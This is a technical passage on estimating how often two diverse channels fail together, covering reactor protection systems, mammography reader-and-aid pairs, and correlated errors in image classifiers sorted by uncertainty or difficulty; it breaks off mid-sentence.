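The formulas of Eckhardt and Lee and of Littlewood and Miller give averages over all pairs that a process might produce, but a system contains one pair, whose joint failure rate may be far from the average. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the average joint rate was 13 in a million, yet 126 of the 162 pairs with one program from each university never failed together. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them, so adding that Irvine program would have brought no benefit. Another Irvine program failed 260 times, but never on the same input as the Virginia program.

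Pairs of programs differ so much because one fault can make a program fail on many inputs of the same class, all of which a program without the fault handles correctly. In Jordan's networks, errors on different images are almost uncorrelated, so pairs differ much less. Two networks would fail together on about 350 of the 10,000 test images, with a standard deviation between pairs of less than 19. The average is therefore a good estimate for any one pair from this population on this test set.

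It is a poorer guide when errors on different inputs tend to occur in the same networks. Jordan also trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Their true error rates had a standard deviation of 0.034% on ordinary photographs and 0.257% on sketches of the same kinds of object. After fine-tuning, the larger version of the language model BERT had a standard deviation of about 2% between runs, ten times that of the smaller version. Other properties can vary far more than accuracy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often a proof could guarantee that small changes to an input would not alter a network's answer. The best and worst of only ten networks, trained from different seeds, differed by 83 percentage points.

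Rare driving conditions may differ from ordinary ones much as sketches differ from the training photographs. A safety case for two particular networks therefore can't rely on their population's average joint failure rate in rare conditions, where hazards are most likely. Testers can still use the population to find out which inputs are hard, then collect more of them before testing the pair itself.

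## Classes fixed in advance: a reactor protection system and a mammography aid

Building many versions shows which inputs are hard for a whole population of channels, but a finished system has only two channels and may have few recorded failures. Its designers usually have other knowledge, such as which equipment each kind of emergency needs or what makes a tumour hard to see on an X-ray film. They can use this knowledge to divide the inputs into classes before anyone counts an error, so nobody can fit the classes to the failures. Engineers used such classes for a nuclear reactor to find the highest joint failure rate that their data allowed. In breast screening, researchers used them to extend the results of a trial to everyday practice.

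### Demand classes in a reactor

A reactor protection system monitors temperatures, pressures and flows, and shuts the reactor down when they leave the safe range. *A conservative bound for the probability of failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2014) studies a system with two channels, either of which can shut the reactor down on its own. Channel X contains software and hardware, while channel Y contains only hardware. The British reactor Sizewell B has such a pair, with a computerised primary system and a hard-wired secondary one.

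A demand on the system begins with an event in the plant, such as the loss of the grid connection or a break in the primary coolant circuit, and different events require different sensors, pumps and valves. Bishop and colleagues put two demands in the same class if the same equipment must work for both. The real system their paper is based on had fewer than 20 classes. Its safety case already contained a hardware failure probability for each class, which engineers typically calculate from the combinations of component failures that would disable the channel. An earthquake that shakes both channels forms a class of its own, with a high failure probability for each channel. The model therefore counts the effect of a common cause only in the class where it acts, whereas a beta factor spreads that effect over all demands.

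If failures are independent within each class, the joint failure rate is again the sum of w_i × p_X(i) × p_Y(i) over the classes. The only figure for the software was its failure probability averaged over all demands, so its part of p_X(i) was unknown. Bishop and colleagues therefore calculated the highest joint rate possible for a given software average.

### Bin-filling

They call their procedure bin-filling, because it pours the software's average failure probability into one class after another:

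1. Order the classes by Y's failure probability, with the highest first.
2. In the first class, raise the software's failure probability until X is certain to fail. Bishop and colleagues make the pessimistic assumption that X's hardware and software never fail on the same demand, so the software's probability can be as high as 1 minus the hardware's.
3. Multiply this probability by the class's share of demands, and subtract the result from the software's average.
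4. Do the same in the next class, and continue until nothing is left. The last class to receive anything may be only partly filled, and the software never fails in the remaining ones.

The order matters because a small amount ε of the software's average, placed in class i, adds ε × p_Y(i) to the joint failure rate. It therefore adds most where Y is weakest. Bishop and colleagues illustrate the procedure with six invented classes and a software average of 0.001:

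| Class | Share of demands | Y fails | X's hardware fails | X's software fails, worst case | Contribution to joint rate (× 10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.994 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.00009 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.720 |
| 3 | 0.0009 | 0.007 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 | 6.300 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.0001 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0 | 0.009 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.036 |

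The worst-case joint failure rate is 7.32 × 10⁻⁶. An engineer who used 0.001 for the software in every class would get 6.80 × 10⁻⁷, which is too low by a factor of 10.76 if the worst case is true.

Classes 1 to 3 together make up one demand in a thousand but account for 97% of the worst-case joint rate. A software failure rate of 0.001, averaged over all demands, could therefore come from a program that fails on almost every demand in these classes and almost never elsewhere. Measuring the average more precisely can't rule this out.

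The less Y's failure rate varies between classes, the less it matters that we don't know where the software fails. In a second invented example, Y fails at a rate of 0.009 on 1% of demands and 0.005 on the rest, and the worst case is only 1.16 times the simple estimate. If Y had the same failure rate in every class, it wouldn't matter where the software failed.

The worst case is pessimistic, but it is much better than what an engineer could claim without classes, which is only that the two channels fail together no more often than the more reliable one fails alone. In the six-class example, the more reliable channel is Y, which fails at a rate of 0.000466. Bin-filling gives a bound 64 times lower because Y works on more than 99% of demands even in its weakest class.

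Bishop and colleagues add that evidence about the software in each class would lower the bound further. For a large reduction, the evidence has to cover all the classes in which Y is weak, not just the worst. If tests showed that the software fails on at most 10% of demands in classes 1 to 3, the bound would fall only to 6.3 × 10⁻⁶, because most of the software's failures could still be in class 4, where Y is nearly as weak. If they showed a rate of at most 1% in each of classes 1 to 4, the bound would fall to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶.

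### Why one channel needs a constant failure rate

Bin-filling multiplies the two channels' failure rates within each class. This is correct if the channels fail independently on any given demand and at least one of them has the same failure probability for every demand in the class. If channel Y fails with probability c on every demand in the class, the joint failure rate is the average of p_X(x) × c, which is c times channel X's average failure rate, however much p_X(x) varies between demands.

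Simple hardware nearly meets this condition, since the probability that a valve sticks hardly depends on the exact temperature reading that triggered the demand. Software doesn't, because a fault may cause a failure on one set of readings but not on a very similar set. Bishop and colleagues therefore restrict the method to systems in which Y is free of such faults. They warn that even a hard-wired channel may not qualify if its logic is complex enough to contain design errors.

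When both systems are neural networks, neither meets the condition. In a class such as "pedestrians at night", each network's failures depend on the particular image, and both may fail on the same images. If Y in the six-class example could also fail on particular demands within a class, the software might fail on exactly those demands. The software's average failure rate of 0.001 is high enough to include all of Y's failures, so the joint rate could reach 0.000466, which would remove the advantage from the classes.

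For hardware, an engineer can allow for small variations by merging similar classes and using the highest failure rate among them, which gives a conservative result. This may not be useful for a trained network, because its highest failure probability on any image in a class may well be 1.

### A bound for two software channels

A bound for two trained networks has to hold whatever happens inside the classes. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Design Diversity*, describe one based on the fact that two channels can't fail together more often than the better one fails alone. This is true in each class separately, so

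p_AB ≤ Σ w_s · min(p_A(s), p_B(s))

The formula requires each channel's failure rate in each class, but no data on joint failures and no assumption of independence. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2003), in *Estimating bounds on the reliability of diverse systems*, stress that such bounds depend heavily on how the failure rates vary between classes. A hypothetical pair of detectors, one weak at night and the other weak by day, shows how much there is to gain:

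| | Day | Night | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| A fails | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.0059 |
| B fails | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.0182 |
| Smaller of the two rates | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0011 |

Without classes, a tester could say only that the joint failure rate is at most A's overall rate of 0.0059. With two classes, the tester can use the lower failure rate in each, which is A's by day and B's at night, and the bound falls to 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.0011.

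The gain disappears if both channels are weak in the same class. If B instead failed on 0.2% of inputs by day and 16.4% at night, its overall rate would still be 0.0182. But A would be the better channel in both classes, so the bound would be 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059, which is A's own failure rate. Dividing the images into classes does not lower the bound for the two pedestrian detectors either, because they have the same failure rate as each other on ordinary images and on hard ones. Their bound is 0.0205, about 26 times their actual joint failure rate.

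Littlewood and colleagues pair the upper bound with an optimistic figure, the joint failure rate if the channels failed independently within each class. They expect failures within a class to be positively correlated, so the true rate should lie between the two. For the day and night detectors in the table, the optimistic figure is 0.000028, about one-fortieth of the upper bound. A tester who knows only the separate failure rates must divide the classes further to narrow this range.

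Dividing the inputs into finer classes can lower the upper bound and never raises it. If every input is its own class and each network's output is fixed, the smaller of the two networks' failure rates in a class is 1 when both fail on that input and 0 otherwise, so the bound equals the joint failure rate. Popov and colleagues report that in some cases one can show, before a system goes into operation, an upper bound very close to its true failure probability.

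Littlewood and colleagues analysed published data from an experiment with several versions of a program. For some usage profiles, the upper bound was lower than the product of the two overall failure rates, which is the figure that assumes independence. Such a low bound is much harder to get with very reliable channels. If two channels each fail once in a thousand inputs, the bound must be below one in a million, so one of them would have to be nearly perfect in almost every part of actual use.

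Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (1999), in *A note on reliability estimation of functionally diverse systems*, argue against skipping the bound and multiplying the channels' overall failure rates, even when the channels use different sensors. If one channel measures temperature and the other pressure, the situations that are difficult for the developers of one are still likely to be difficult for the developers of the other, so it is more realistic to expect positively correlated failures than independent ones.

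Test data also introduce an error, because the formula uses the smaller of two measured rates, which tends to be too low. If both networks have a true failure rate of 1% on night images, and a tester tries each on a separate set of 200, chance differences will make the smaller measured rate average about 0.6%. A tester can avoid this by deciding from other evidence which channel to rely on in each class, or by using upper confidence limits that allow for the choice. Littlewood and colleagues recommend confidence limits especially when a channel has failed rarely or never in the test, since a measured rate of zero would make the bound for that class zero.

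### A reader and a computer aid

The upper bound applies to two channels that work separately, but in breast screening the second channel is a person who sees the first one's output. A computer aid marks places that look suspicious on a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. A trained reader then uses the images and the marks to decide whether to recall the patient for further tests. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) models how often such a pair misses a cancer.

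They first considered treating the reader and the aid as parallel channels. If the reader examines the films alone and looks at the marks afterwards, a suspicious feature goes unnoticed only when both miss it. But the reader must also judge whether the feature is cancer, and nobody can observe where noticing ends and judging begins. A reader might also judge a feature differently because the aid marked it.

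They therefore settled on a model in which the aid acts first and may influence the reader in any way. For each class of cancers s, it needs the probability m_s that the aid fails to mark the cancer, and two probabilities that the reader misses it: h_s when the aid has failed and g_s when it has succeeded. The probability that the pair misses a cancer is

P(missed) = Σ w_s · [m_s · h_s + (1 − m_s) · g_s]

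where w_s is the share of cancers in class s. Strigini and colleagues give a numerical example with two classes. They chose the values for illustration, but consider their orders of magnitude realistic.

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the trial | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Share in the clinic | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Aid fails (m) | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Reader misses, given that the aid failed (h) | 0.18 | 0.90 |
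| Reader misses, given that the aid succeeded (g) | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Cancer missed | 0.143 | 0.605 |

Trials of such aids include a far higher proportion of cancers than a clinic sees, because fewer than 1% of women who come for screening have cancer and a trial with so few would take too long. Organisers may also include a larger proportion of difficult cancers, as in the example. There, the pair misses 0.8 × 0.143 + 0.2 × 0.605 = 23.5% of the cancers in the trial. Re-weighting keeps the miss rate for each class but replaces the trial's shares of easy and difficult cancers with the clinic's, which gives 0.9 × 0.143 + 0.1 × 0.605 = 18.9%.

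The terms m_s × h_s represent joint failures, in which the aid doesn't mark the cancer and the reader also misses it. Joint failures make up 8.4% of cancers in the trial and 4.8% in the clinic. Re-weighting lowers the joint failure rate by over 40% but the overall miss rate by only a fifth, because joint failures are concentrated in the difficult class. Even in the clinic, where one cancer in ten is difficult, about three quarters of joint failures come from that class.

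Improving the aid would help more on difficult cancers than on easy ones, even though difficult cancers are nine times rarer. Cutting the aid's failure rate on difficult cancers to a tenth of its current value would reduce the clinic's miss rate from 18.9% to 17.1%. The same improvement on easy cancers would reduce it only to 18.7%, because readers do almost as well on easy cancers without a correct mark. This forecast assumes that h and g stay the same when the aid improves.

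### When readers respond to the aid

Re-weighting changes the shares w_s but not the failure rates. Readers in a clinic, however, may behave differently from readers in a trial. They may be less alert when cancers are rare, or may have learned to rely on the aid. The proportion of healthy patients doesn't appear in the formula for missed cancers, so it can affect the result only through such changes in behaviour.

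In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) found signs that readers respond to an aid's mistakes. They chose 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the aid had missed by marking only other places or nothing at all. Twenty readers saw the cases with the aid's output, and 19 others saw them without it.

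| Aid's output | Number of cancers | Recalled by readers without the aid | Recalled by readers with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer marked | 10 | 90% | 81% |
| Only other places marked | 11 | 66% | 53% |
| Nothing marked | 9 | 46% | 21% |

The readers without the aid couldn't have been influenced by it, so their results measure shared difficulty. They missed 10% of the cancers the aid had marked and about 43% of those it hadn't. Readers with the aid missed about 61% of the unmarked cancers. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers had come to take an unmarked film as reassurance that the patient was healthy.

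Different people took part in the two studies, and the researchers could not assign them at random, so differences between the readers may explain some of the gap. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Excluding those six, the recall rates for cancers that the aid did not mark were 54% for readers without the aid and 33% for readers with it, still a large difference. Readers with the aid had used it in an earlier trial, where it missed far fewer cancers, and nobody told them that this set was different. Of the ten who later answered a questionnaire, four thought that the aid had missed the same proportion as before. The probability h may therefore depend on how reliable readers believe the aid to be, as well as on the cancer. A trial in which the aid fails unusually often could then give a misleading h for the clinic, even within the right class.

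An average over readers can hide such effects. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) re-analysed that earlier trial, in which 50 readers each examined 180 cases, including 60 cancers, with and without the aid. The original analysis found no significant effect. In the re-analysis, the aid raised the proportion of cancers recalled by 1.6 percentage points for the 44 less able readers on the 45 easier cancers, but lowered it by 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7) for the six most able readers on the 15 harder cancers.

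Povyakalo and colleagues defined a cancer's difficulty as the proportion of readers who missed it without the aid. This proportion estimates θ(x), with readers in place of program versions. They set the boundaries between easy and hard cancers, and between more and less able readers, after analysing the errors. They call the analysis exploratory, and of its two main results, the one for the six best readers is less robust. A trial with classes fixed beforehand would be a fairer test of whether aids hinder expert readers on hard cancers.

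### The mix within a class

Two networks that run separately don't respond to each other, so re-weighting their failure rates avoids the problem of changing behaviour. The resulting estimate can still be wrong if a class contains different kinds of input. In the numerical example, readers miss 90% of difficult cancers when the aid has failed and 40% when it has succeeded. Strigini and colleagues point out that the class may contain some cancers on which readers and the aid both tend to succeed and others on which both tend to fail, which could produce this gap even if a correct mark doesn't help readers much.

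Nearly the same figures can arise without any influence from the aid if the difficult class has two halves. In one half, the reader misses every cancer and the aid misses 71%. In the other, the reader misses 20% and the aid 10%. If the two fail independently within each half, the reader misses 90% of the cancers that the aid fails to mark and 40% of those that it marks. Improving the aid would not reduce the reader's misses, because its marks don't change what the reader does. But the model with a single difficult class would predict that cutting the aid's failures to a tenth would reduce misses in that class from 60.5% to 42.1%.

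The hidden mix also affects re-weighting. If the cancers that every reader misses made up half of the difficult class in the trial but only a quarter in the clinic, the miss rate for difficult cancers in the clinic would be 40% instead of about 60%. The overall rate there would be about 16.9%, but re-weighting would give 18.9%, even with the correct share of difficult cancers. Re-weighting is sound only if the failure rates carry over from the trial to the clinic, which requires either that all inputs in a class are about equally hard or that the mix within each class is the same in both places.

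Clinicians may be able to judge difficulty well enough to form such classes. Alberdi and colleagues asked six experienced readers to estimate how many of their colleagues would recall each of the 30 cancers. The estimates had a correlation of 0.84 with the actual numbers. This probably overstates the readers' ability somewhat, because they knew where each cancer was, belonged to the group whose decisions they were estimating, and could look at their own earlier decisions. To fix classes for a new trial, experts would have to rate the films before anyone read them for the trial.

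### Moving the two networks to another road

The mix of inputs also affects how often the two pedestrian detectors fail together. If a car moves to a region with fewer street lights, where hard images make up 0.5% of inputs instead of 0.1%, re-weighting triples the estimated joint failure rate from 0.0008 to 0.0024.

The result depends on the new hard images being like the old ones. If the old ones were an even mix of two kinds, with failure rates of 88.7% and 11.3%, and all the additional hard images were of the first kind, the joint failure rate would be 0.0039, over 60% higher than the re-weighted estimate. A tester can check for such a shift without waiting for many joint failures. Each network should fail on about half of the hard images in the new region if the mix is unchanged, but on 81% of them if it has shifted in this way. Thirty labelled hard images from that region would usually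 be enough to tell the two cases apart.

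## Small image classifiers sorted by their own uncertainty

Dividing inputs into classes before a test requires knowing what makes them hard, as engineers do for a reactor and radiologists do for a mammogram. There may be no one who knows this for handwritten letters or photographs of animals. A tester can instead sort the images by the networks' own uncertainty. Gottschalk and colleagues did this with small networks to see whether failures become independent among images of similar difficulty.

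### Networks with separate training data

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of convolutional networks, a standard kind of image classifier, on two datasets. EMNIST contains handwritten letters in 26 classes, and CIFAR10 contains the small photographs on which Jordan retrained networks thousands of times. The basic network had two convolutional layers and an output layer. The two networks in a pair could differ in three ways: each could learn from its own half of the training data, one could have a third convolutional layer, and they could draw their starting weights by different rules. This gives eight combinations, and they ran each one ten times.

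The error correlation φ ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Changing the architecture or the rule for starting weights moved it by no more than 0.01. Only training on separate data clearly lowered it, from 0.71 to about 0.58 on EMNIST and from about 0.74 to about 0.66 on CIFAR10. For every combination, a χ² test rejected the hypothesis that errors were independent.

The lower φ did not reduce joint failures. If both networks fail at the same rate p, the joint failure rate is φp(1 − p) + p². The table shows the results of this formula for pairs that differ only in their training data.

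| | EMNIST, same data | EMNIST, separate data | CIFAR10, same data | CIFAR10, separate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error correlation φ | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Each network fails | 8.8% | 10.4% | 27.7% | 33.9% |
| Both fail | 6.5% | 6.5% | 22.3% | 26.3% |
| Both would fail if independent | 0.8% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 11.5% |

Networks trained on separate data were less accurate, which cancelled the benefit of their lower φ on EMNIST and outweighed it on CIFAR10. The lower accuracy is puzzling, because Gottschalk and colleagues state that they gave every network half of the training data to make the comparison fair. Even if the separately trained networks had been as accurate as the others, a φ of 0.58 would have reduced joint failures on EMNIST only from 6.5% to 5.4%.

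### Eight bins of uncertainty

A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns its scores into a probability q for each class. The entropy of these probabilities, −Σ q ln q, measures how uncertain the network is. With ten classes, it ranges from zero, when one class has all the probability, to 2.30, when all ten are equally likely. A network that gives 99% to "ship" has an entropy of at most 0.08, while one that splits the probability evenly between "ship" and "airplane" has an entropy of 0.69.

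Gottschalk and colleagues added the two networks' entropies for each test image, sorted the images by the sum, and cut the list into eight equal bins. A bin holds 1,250 images for CIFAR10 and 8,200 for EMNIST. They then calculated φ within each bin. These are the results for the same four kinds of pair, with bin 1 the most confident:

| Bin | EMNIST, same data | EMNIST, separate data | CIFAR10, same data | CIFAR10, separate data |
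|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

Across all eight combinations, φ in the least confident bin was between 0.23 and 0.45, and the χ² tests still rejected independence. With 1,250 images, such a test rejects independence at the 5% level when φ exceeds about 0.055, so even the lowest value was about four times the threshold.

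### Why a φ of 1 can be harmless

These figures don't establish that the confident bins are the dangerous ones, because φ depends on how common errors are, and Gottschalk and colleagues give no error rates for the bins. Two invented bins of 1,250 images illustrate the problem. In the confident bin, both networks fail on the same two images and no others, so φ is 1. In the uncertain bin, each network fails on half the images, so φ could be much lower and the networks could still fail together on far more images.

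| | Confident bin | Uncertain bin |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation φ | 1 | 0.25 |
| Each network fails | 0.16% | 50% |
| Both fail | 0.16% | 31.25% |
| Both would fail if independent | 0.0003% | 25% |
| Excess over independence | 0.16% | 6.25% |

The uncertain bin has about 390 joint failures and the confident bin has two. The excess over what independent failures would produce is also 39 times larger in the uncertain bin. φ is higher in the confident bin because it divides this excess by p(1 − p), which is tiny when errors are rare.

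The high values in the confident bins are also partly a result of the sorting. If both networks fail at rate p and exactly one of them fails on a share d of the images, then

φ = 1 − d / [2p(1 − p)]

Two confident networks usually choose the same class, so they are both right or both wrong. That makes d almost zero and φ almost 1, however few errors there are. Two uncertain networks often choose different classes, of which at most one can be correct, so d is larger and φ is lower. Sorting the images by summed entropy therefore partly sorts them by whether the networks agree.

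With so few errors, φ is also unstable. If the networks shared only one of their two errors in the confident bin instead of both, φ would drop from 1 to 0.5. φ also can't reach 1 if the networks have different failure rates. If A fails on 1% of a bin and B on 4%, φ is at most 0.49, even when B fails every time A does. If either network makes no errors in a bin, φ is undefined.

For each bin, a tester should therefore report each network's failure rate, the joint failure rate, and the excess of the joint rate over the product of the two single rates. The tester should also report the number of failures behind each rate, because two joint failures in 1,250 images (0.16%) are compatible with a true rate of about 0.5%. The excesses, weighted by each bin's share of the inputs, add up to the within-stratum term of the covariance, but the values of φ can't be combined this way.

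A φ near 1 is still a reason for caution in some designs. Suppose a system acts only on images in the confident bin and passes all others to a person. Its failure rate on the images it handles is 0.16%, the same as either network's alone. The second network may have helped decide which images went into the confident bin, but it catches none of the remaining errors.

### What the remaining correlation can come from

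Correlation within a stratum can come from differences in difficulty alone, as in the example with two kinds of hard pedestrian image. For two networks drawn independently from the same training process, the expected correlation within any group of images fixed beforehand is approximately

φ ≈ Var(θ) / [μ(1 − μ)]

where θ is the difficulty of an image and μ is its average in the group. A group made up equally of images on which networks fail 25% of the time and images on which they fail 75% of the time has a μ of 0.5 and a variance of 0.0625. φ is then 0.25, about what Gottschalk and colleagues found in their least confident CIFAR10 bins. Their bins may simply mix images of different difficulty, either because eight bins are too few or because entropy is a poor measure of difficulty.

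### Training against shared errors

Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to remove the dependence by changing how the networks learn. Whenever one network misclassified a training image, a penalty discouraged the other from choosing the same wrong class. With a moderate penalty, φ on EMNIST fell from about 0.7 to about 0.5, and the accuracy of the pair's combined prediction rose by almost one percentage point from 93.5%. With a very heavy penalty, φ fell below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy dropped from 91% to about 72%.

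In the least confident EMNIST bin, the moderate penalty reduced φ from 0.44 to 0.07. The researchers consider even 0.07 too high to assume conditional independence, and with 8,200 images a χ² test would easily detect it. But its practical effect may be small. If each network failed on 40% of the images in that bin, a φ of 0.07 would raise the joint failure rate only from 16% to 17.7%. On CIFAR10, the same penalty reduced φ in the last bin only from 0.33 to 0.21.

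Giving each network a different view of the object lowered the correlation much more. Gottschalk and colleagues used three-dimensional models of handwritten digits to show each of five networks the same digit from a different angle.

| | Five networks, same letter image | Five networks, different views of a digit |
|---|---|---|
| Average φ between pairs | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| A single network fails | about 9% | 18% to 30% |
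| All five fail | 4% | 3% |

The networks with different views were individually much worse, yet all five failed together slightly less often, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differ. If the failures of the networks with different views had been independent, all five would have failed together about 0.09% of the time (the product of their failure rates), one thirtieth of the observed rate. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that views of a toy digit can't stand in for physically different sensors such as cameras and radar.

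### Errors in the easy bin

A tester can calculate summed entropy without knowing the correct answer, so a car could record it on every drive to measure how often each bin occurs in actual use. But the score comes from the two networks under test. If both call a pedestrian a road sign with 99% confidence, their entropies are low and the image goes into the "easy" bin. Testers who check only uncertain images to save labelling effort would miss this joint failure.

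On average, confidence falls as inputs get harder. *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?* (2025) tested several classifiers on generated images at three levels of difficulty, and their confidence fell with each increase in difficulty. But models can still make confident errors, and these can recur. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) measured language models' confidence by how much their repeated answers agreed. On 28% of the cases from GPQA, a multiple-choice test, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every person who ran it. Some of this confidence came from a bias toward certain answer positions.

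The images in each bin also change with the networks, because a different pair has different entropies. When the penalty against shared errors reduced φ in the last EMNIST bin from 0.44 to 0.07, some of the drop may have come from a change in which images were in the bin. To compare two pairs fairly, a tester has to sort the images once, by a score that depends on neither pair.

### Difficulty measured by other models

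Other models can supply a difficulty score for each image, based on either their agreement or their errors. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) bases its measure of difficulty on how many models give an image the same label, correct or not. An image that every model mislabels in the same way would therefore count as easy, although it would count as hard if the score were the share of other models that fail.

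The other models should also be unlike the tested ones. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) leaves out the tested model's whole family when it counts how many models share a wrong answer. In one of its two domains, a model kept its wrong answer after a change to the image 61% of the time if at least three quarters of the other models had given the same answer, and 27% of the time if at most a quarter had. The paper notes that this doesn't prove the original labels correct, and some confident shared errors are errors in the labels.

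Item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams, refines the share of models that fail. Martínez-Plumed, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *When AI Difficulty is Easy*, apply it to 18 collections of test items, including CIFAR10 with the results of 156 models. The theory gives each model an ability s and each image a difficulty b, and assumes that

P(model is correct) = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(s − b)])

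A model whose ability equals the image's difficulty has an even chance of being right. The discrimination parameter a describes how sharply the image separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting these numbers to the table of right and wrong answers gives less influence to a model that fails on easy images and succeeds on hard ones.

For some images a is negative, meaning stronger models fail on them more often than weaker ones. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also test versions of their method that drop these images. Dropping them would be a mistake in a study of joint failure, because two strong networks are especially likely to fail on them together.

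Applying the method to a new image takes a lot of computation, because all the models have to classify it first. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues therefore trained further networks to predict difficulty from the image alone. This worked well for most of their image collections, but all three kinds of network they tried did poorly on CIFAR10.

### What a difficulty score can absorb

A difficulty score fitted to other models' failures counts anything those models have in common as difficulty, including the effect of wrong labels in a shared training set. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows how much this can change the apparent dependence between language models. When the analysis allowed questions to differ in difficulty, the remaining correlations shrank greatly, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Both analyses used the same answers, so the models failed together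 equally often in each.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates the two kinds of dependence for questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. Repeated answers from one model were almost uncorrelated once the analysis removed the average error for each question. But the average errors of different models had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures that give less weight to extreme values. The models tend to miss the same questions in the same direction, so combining their answers removes less of the error than an assessor might expect from the first result alone.

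A single difficulty score may also not be enough. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that item response theory assumes a model's answers are independent once its ability is known, and that another factor shared by two items would break this assumption. For example, two images might be equally difficult, one because it is dark and the other because of an unusual viewpoint. Networks that share a weakness on dark images would then fail together on them more often than the difficulty score predicts.

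### Human judgement and prediction depth

People can supply a difficulty score that doesn't depend on any model's errors. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compares reasoning models with a nationwide group of people who took the same exam, and scores each question by the share of people who got it wrong. Disagreement among the models predicts their accuracy better than this human error rate does. *KCSAT-ML* still uses the human rate, because a scale built from the models' weaknesses couldn't show whether the models struggle with the same questions as people.

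Networks may fail on images that people find easy. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova, 2025) compares three measures of image difficulty on the 10,000 CIFAR10 test images. The first is the share of 51 human annotators who disagreed with the original label. The second is the share of an image's nearest neighbours, compared pixel by pixel, that belong to another class. The third, prediction depth, is measured inside the tested network. The network misclassified some images that were easy by all three measures, including a truck without a cab and an airplane seen directly from the side, which it classified as a ship.

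Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) introduced prediction depth in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*. For a new image, they find the 30 training images that the network represents most similarly after each of several layers, and take the most common class among them. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this class always matches the network's final answer. It tends to be greater for confusing images than for easy ones.

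Depths from different training runs and similar architectures agree well, so a tester could use depths from a network outside the pair. But this wouldn't solve the problem of confident shared errors. Baldock and colleagues find that an early answer is usually the one most networks give, whether right or wrong. For instance, the network mistakes birds in flight against a blue sky for airplanes.

Researchers can recognise such images by measuring the depth twice, once in networks that never saw the image in training and once in networks trained on it with its label. For an image of a flying bird, the prediction of networks that never saw it settles on the wrong class in an early layer, while the prediction of networks trained on it settles in a late layer because they have trouble connecting the image with other birds. Images with wrong labels show the same pattern, so someone still has to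 look at the images to tell the two kinds apart.

The second depth also identifies images that only the later layers get wrong. On 100 images, the class that Baldock and colleagues read off after a middle layer was correct 98% of the time, while the full network was correct 25% of the time. They used the true labels to choose these images, so the middle layer's advantage might be much smaller on other images. Still, the result shows that two networks can fail together on an image that contains enough information for a correct answer.

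### Sorting the same images again

Gottschalk and colleagues trained enough networks to repeat their test using a difficulty score computed from networks outside the pair being tested. Ten runs of one combination produce twenty networks. When the two networks in a pair share their training data, architecture and rule for starting weights, a tester could set aside one pair, sort the images by how many of the other eighteen networks fail on them, and repeat this for every pair. Images that most networks confidently get wrong would then be ranked as hard.

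If φ fell close to zero within narrow bins, the correlation in the original bins would mostly reflect how poorly entropy measures difficulty. Some correlation would probably remain, because eighteen networks give only a rough difficulty score. The score must also come from other training runs, because two difficulty scores from the same run share some of that run's noise. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) found a correlation of 0.28 between the errors of two such scores. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that even repeated scoring of one unchanged language model can move items between difficulty levels.

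## ImageNet images that every network gets right or wrong

The number of networks that fail on an image is a good difficulty score only if many networks are tested. Researchers have tried nearly every design of image classifier on ImageNet, whose validation set has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2022) compared such classifiers image by image. On more than half of the photographs, all or nearly all of the classifiers succeeded or failed together. Meding and colleagues call an image "trivial" if the classifiers get it right and "impossible" if they get it wrong.

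### Error consistency

They measured dependence with error consistency, κ, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced to compare the mistakes of networks with those of people. The observed agreement c_obs is the share of images on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong. If they failed independently at rates p_A and p_B, the agreement would be

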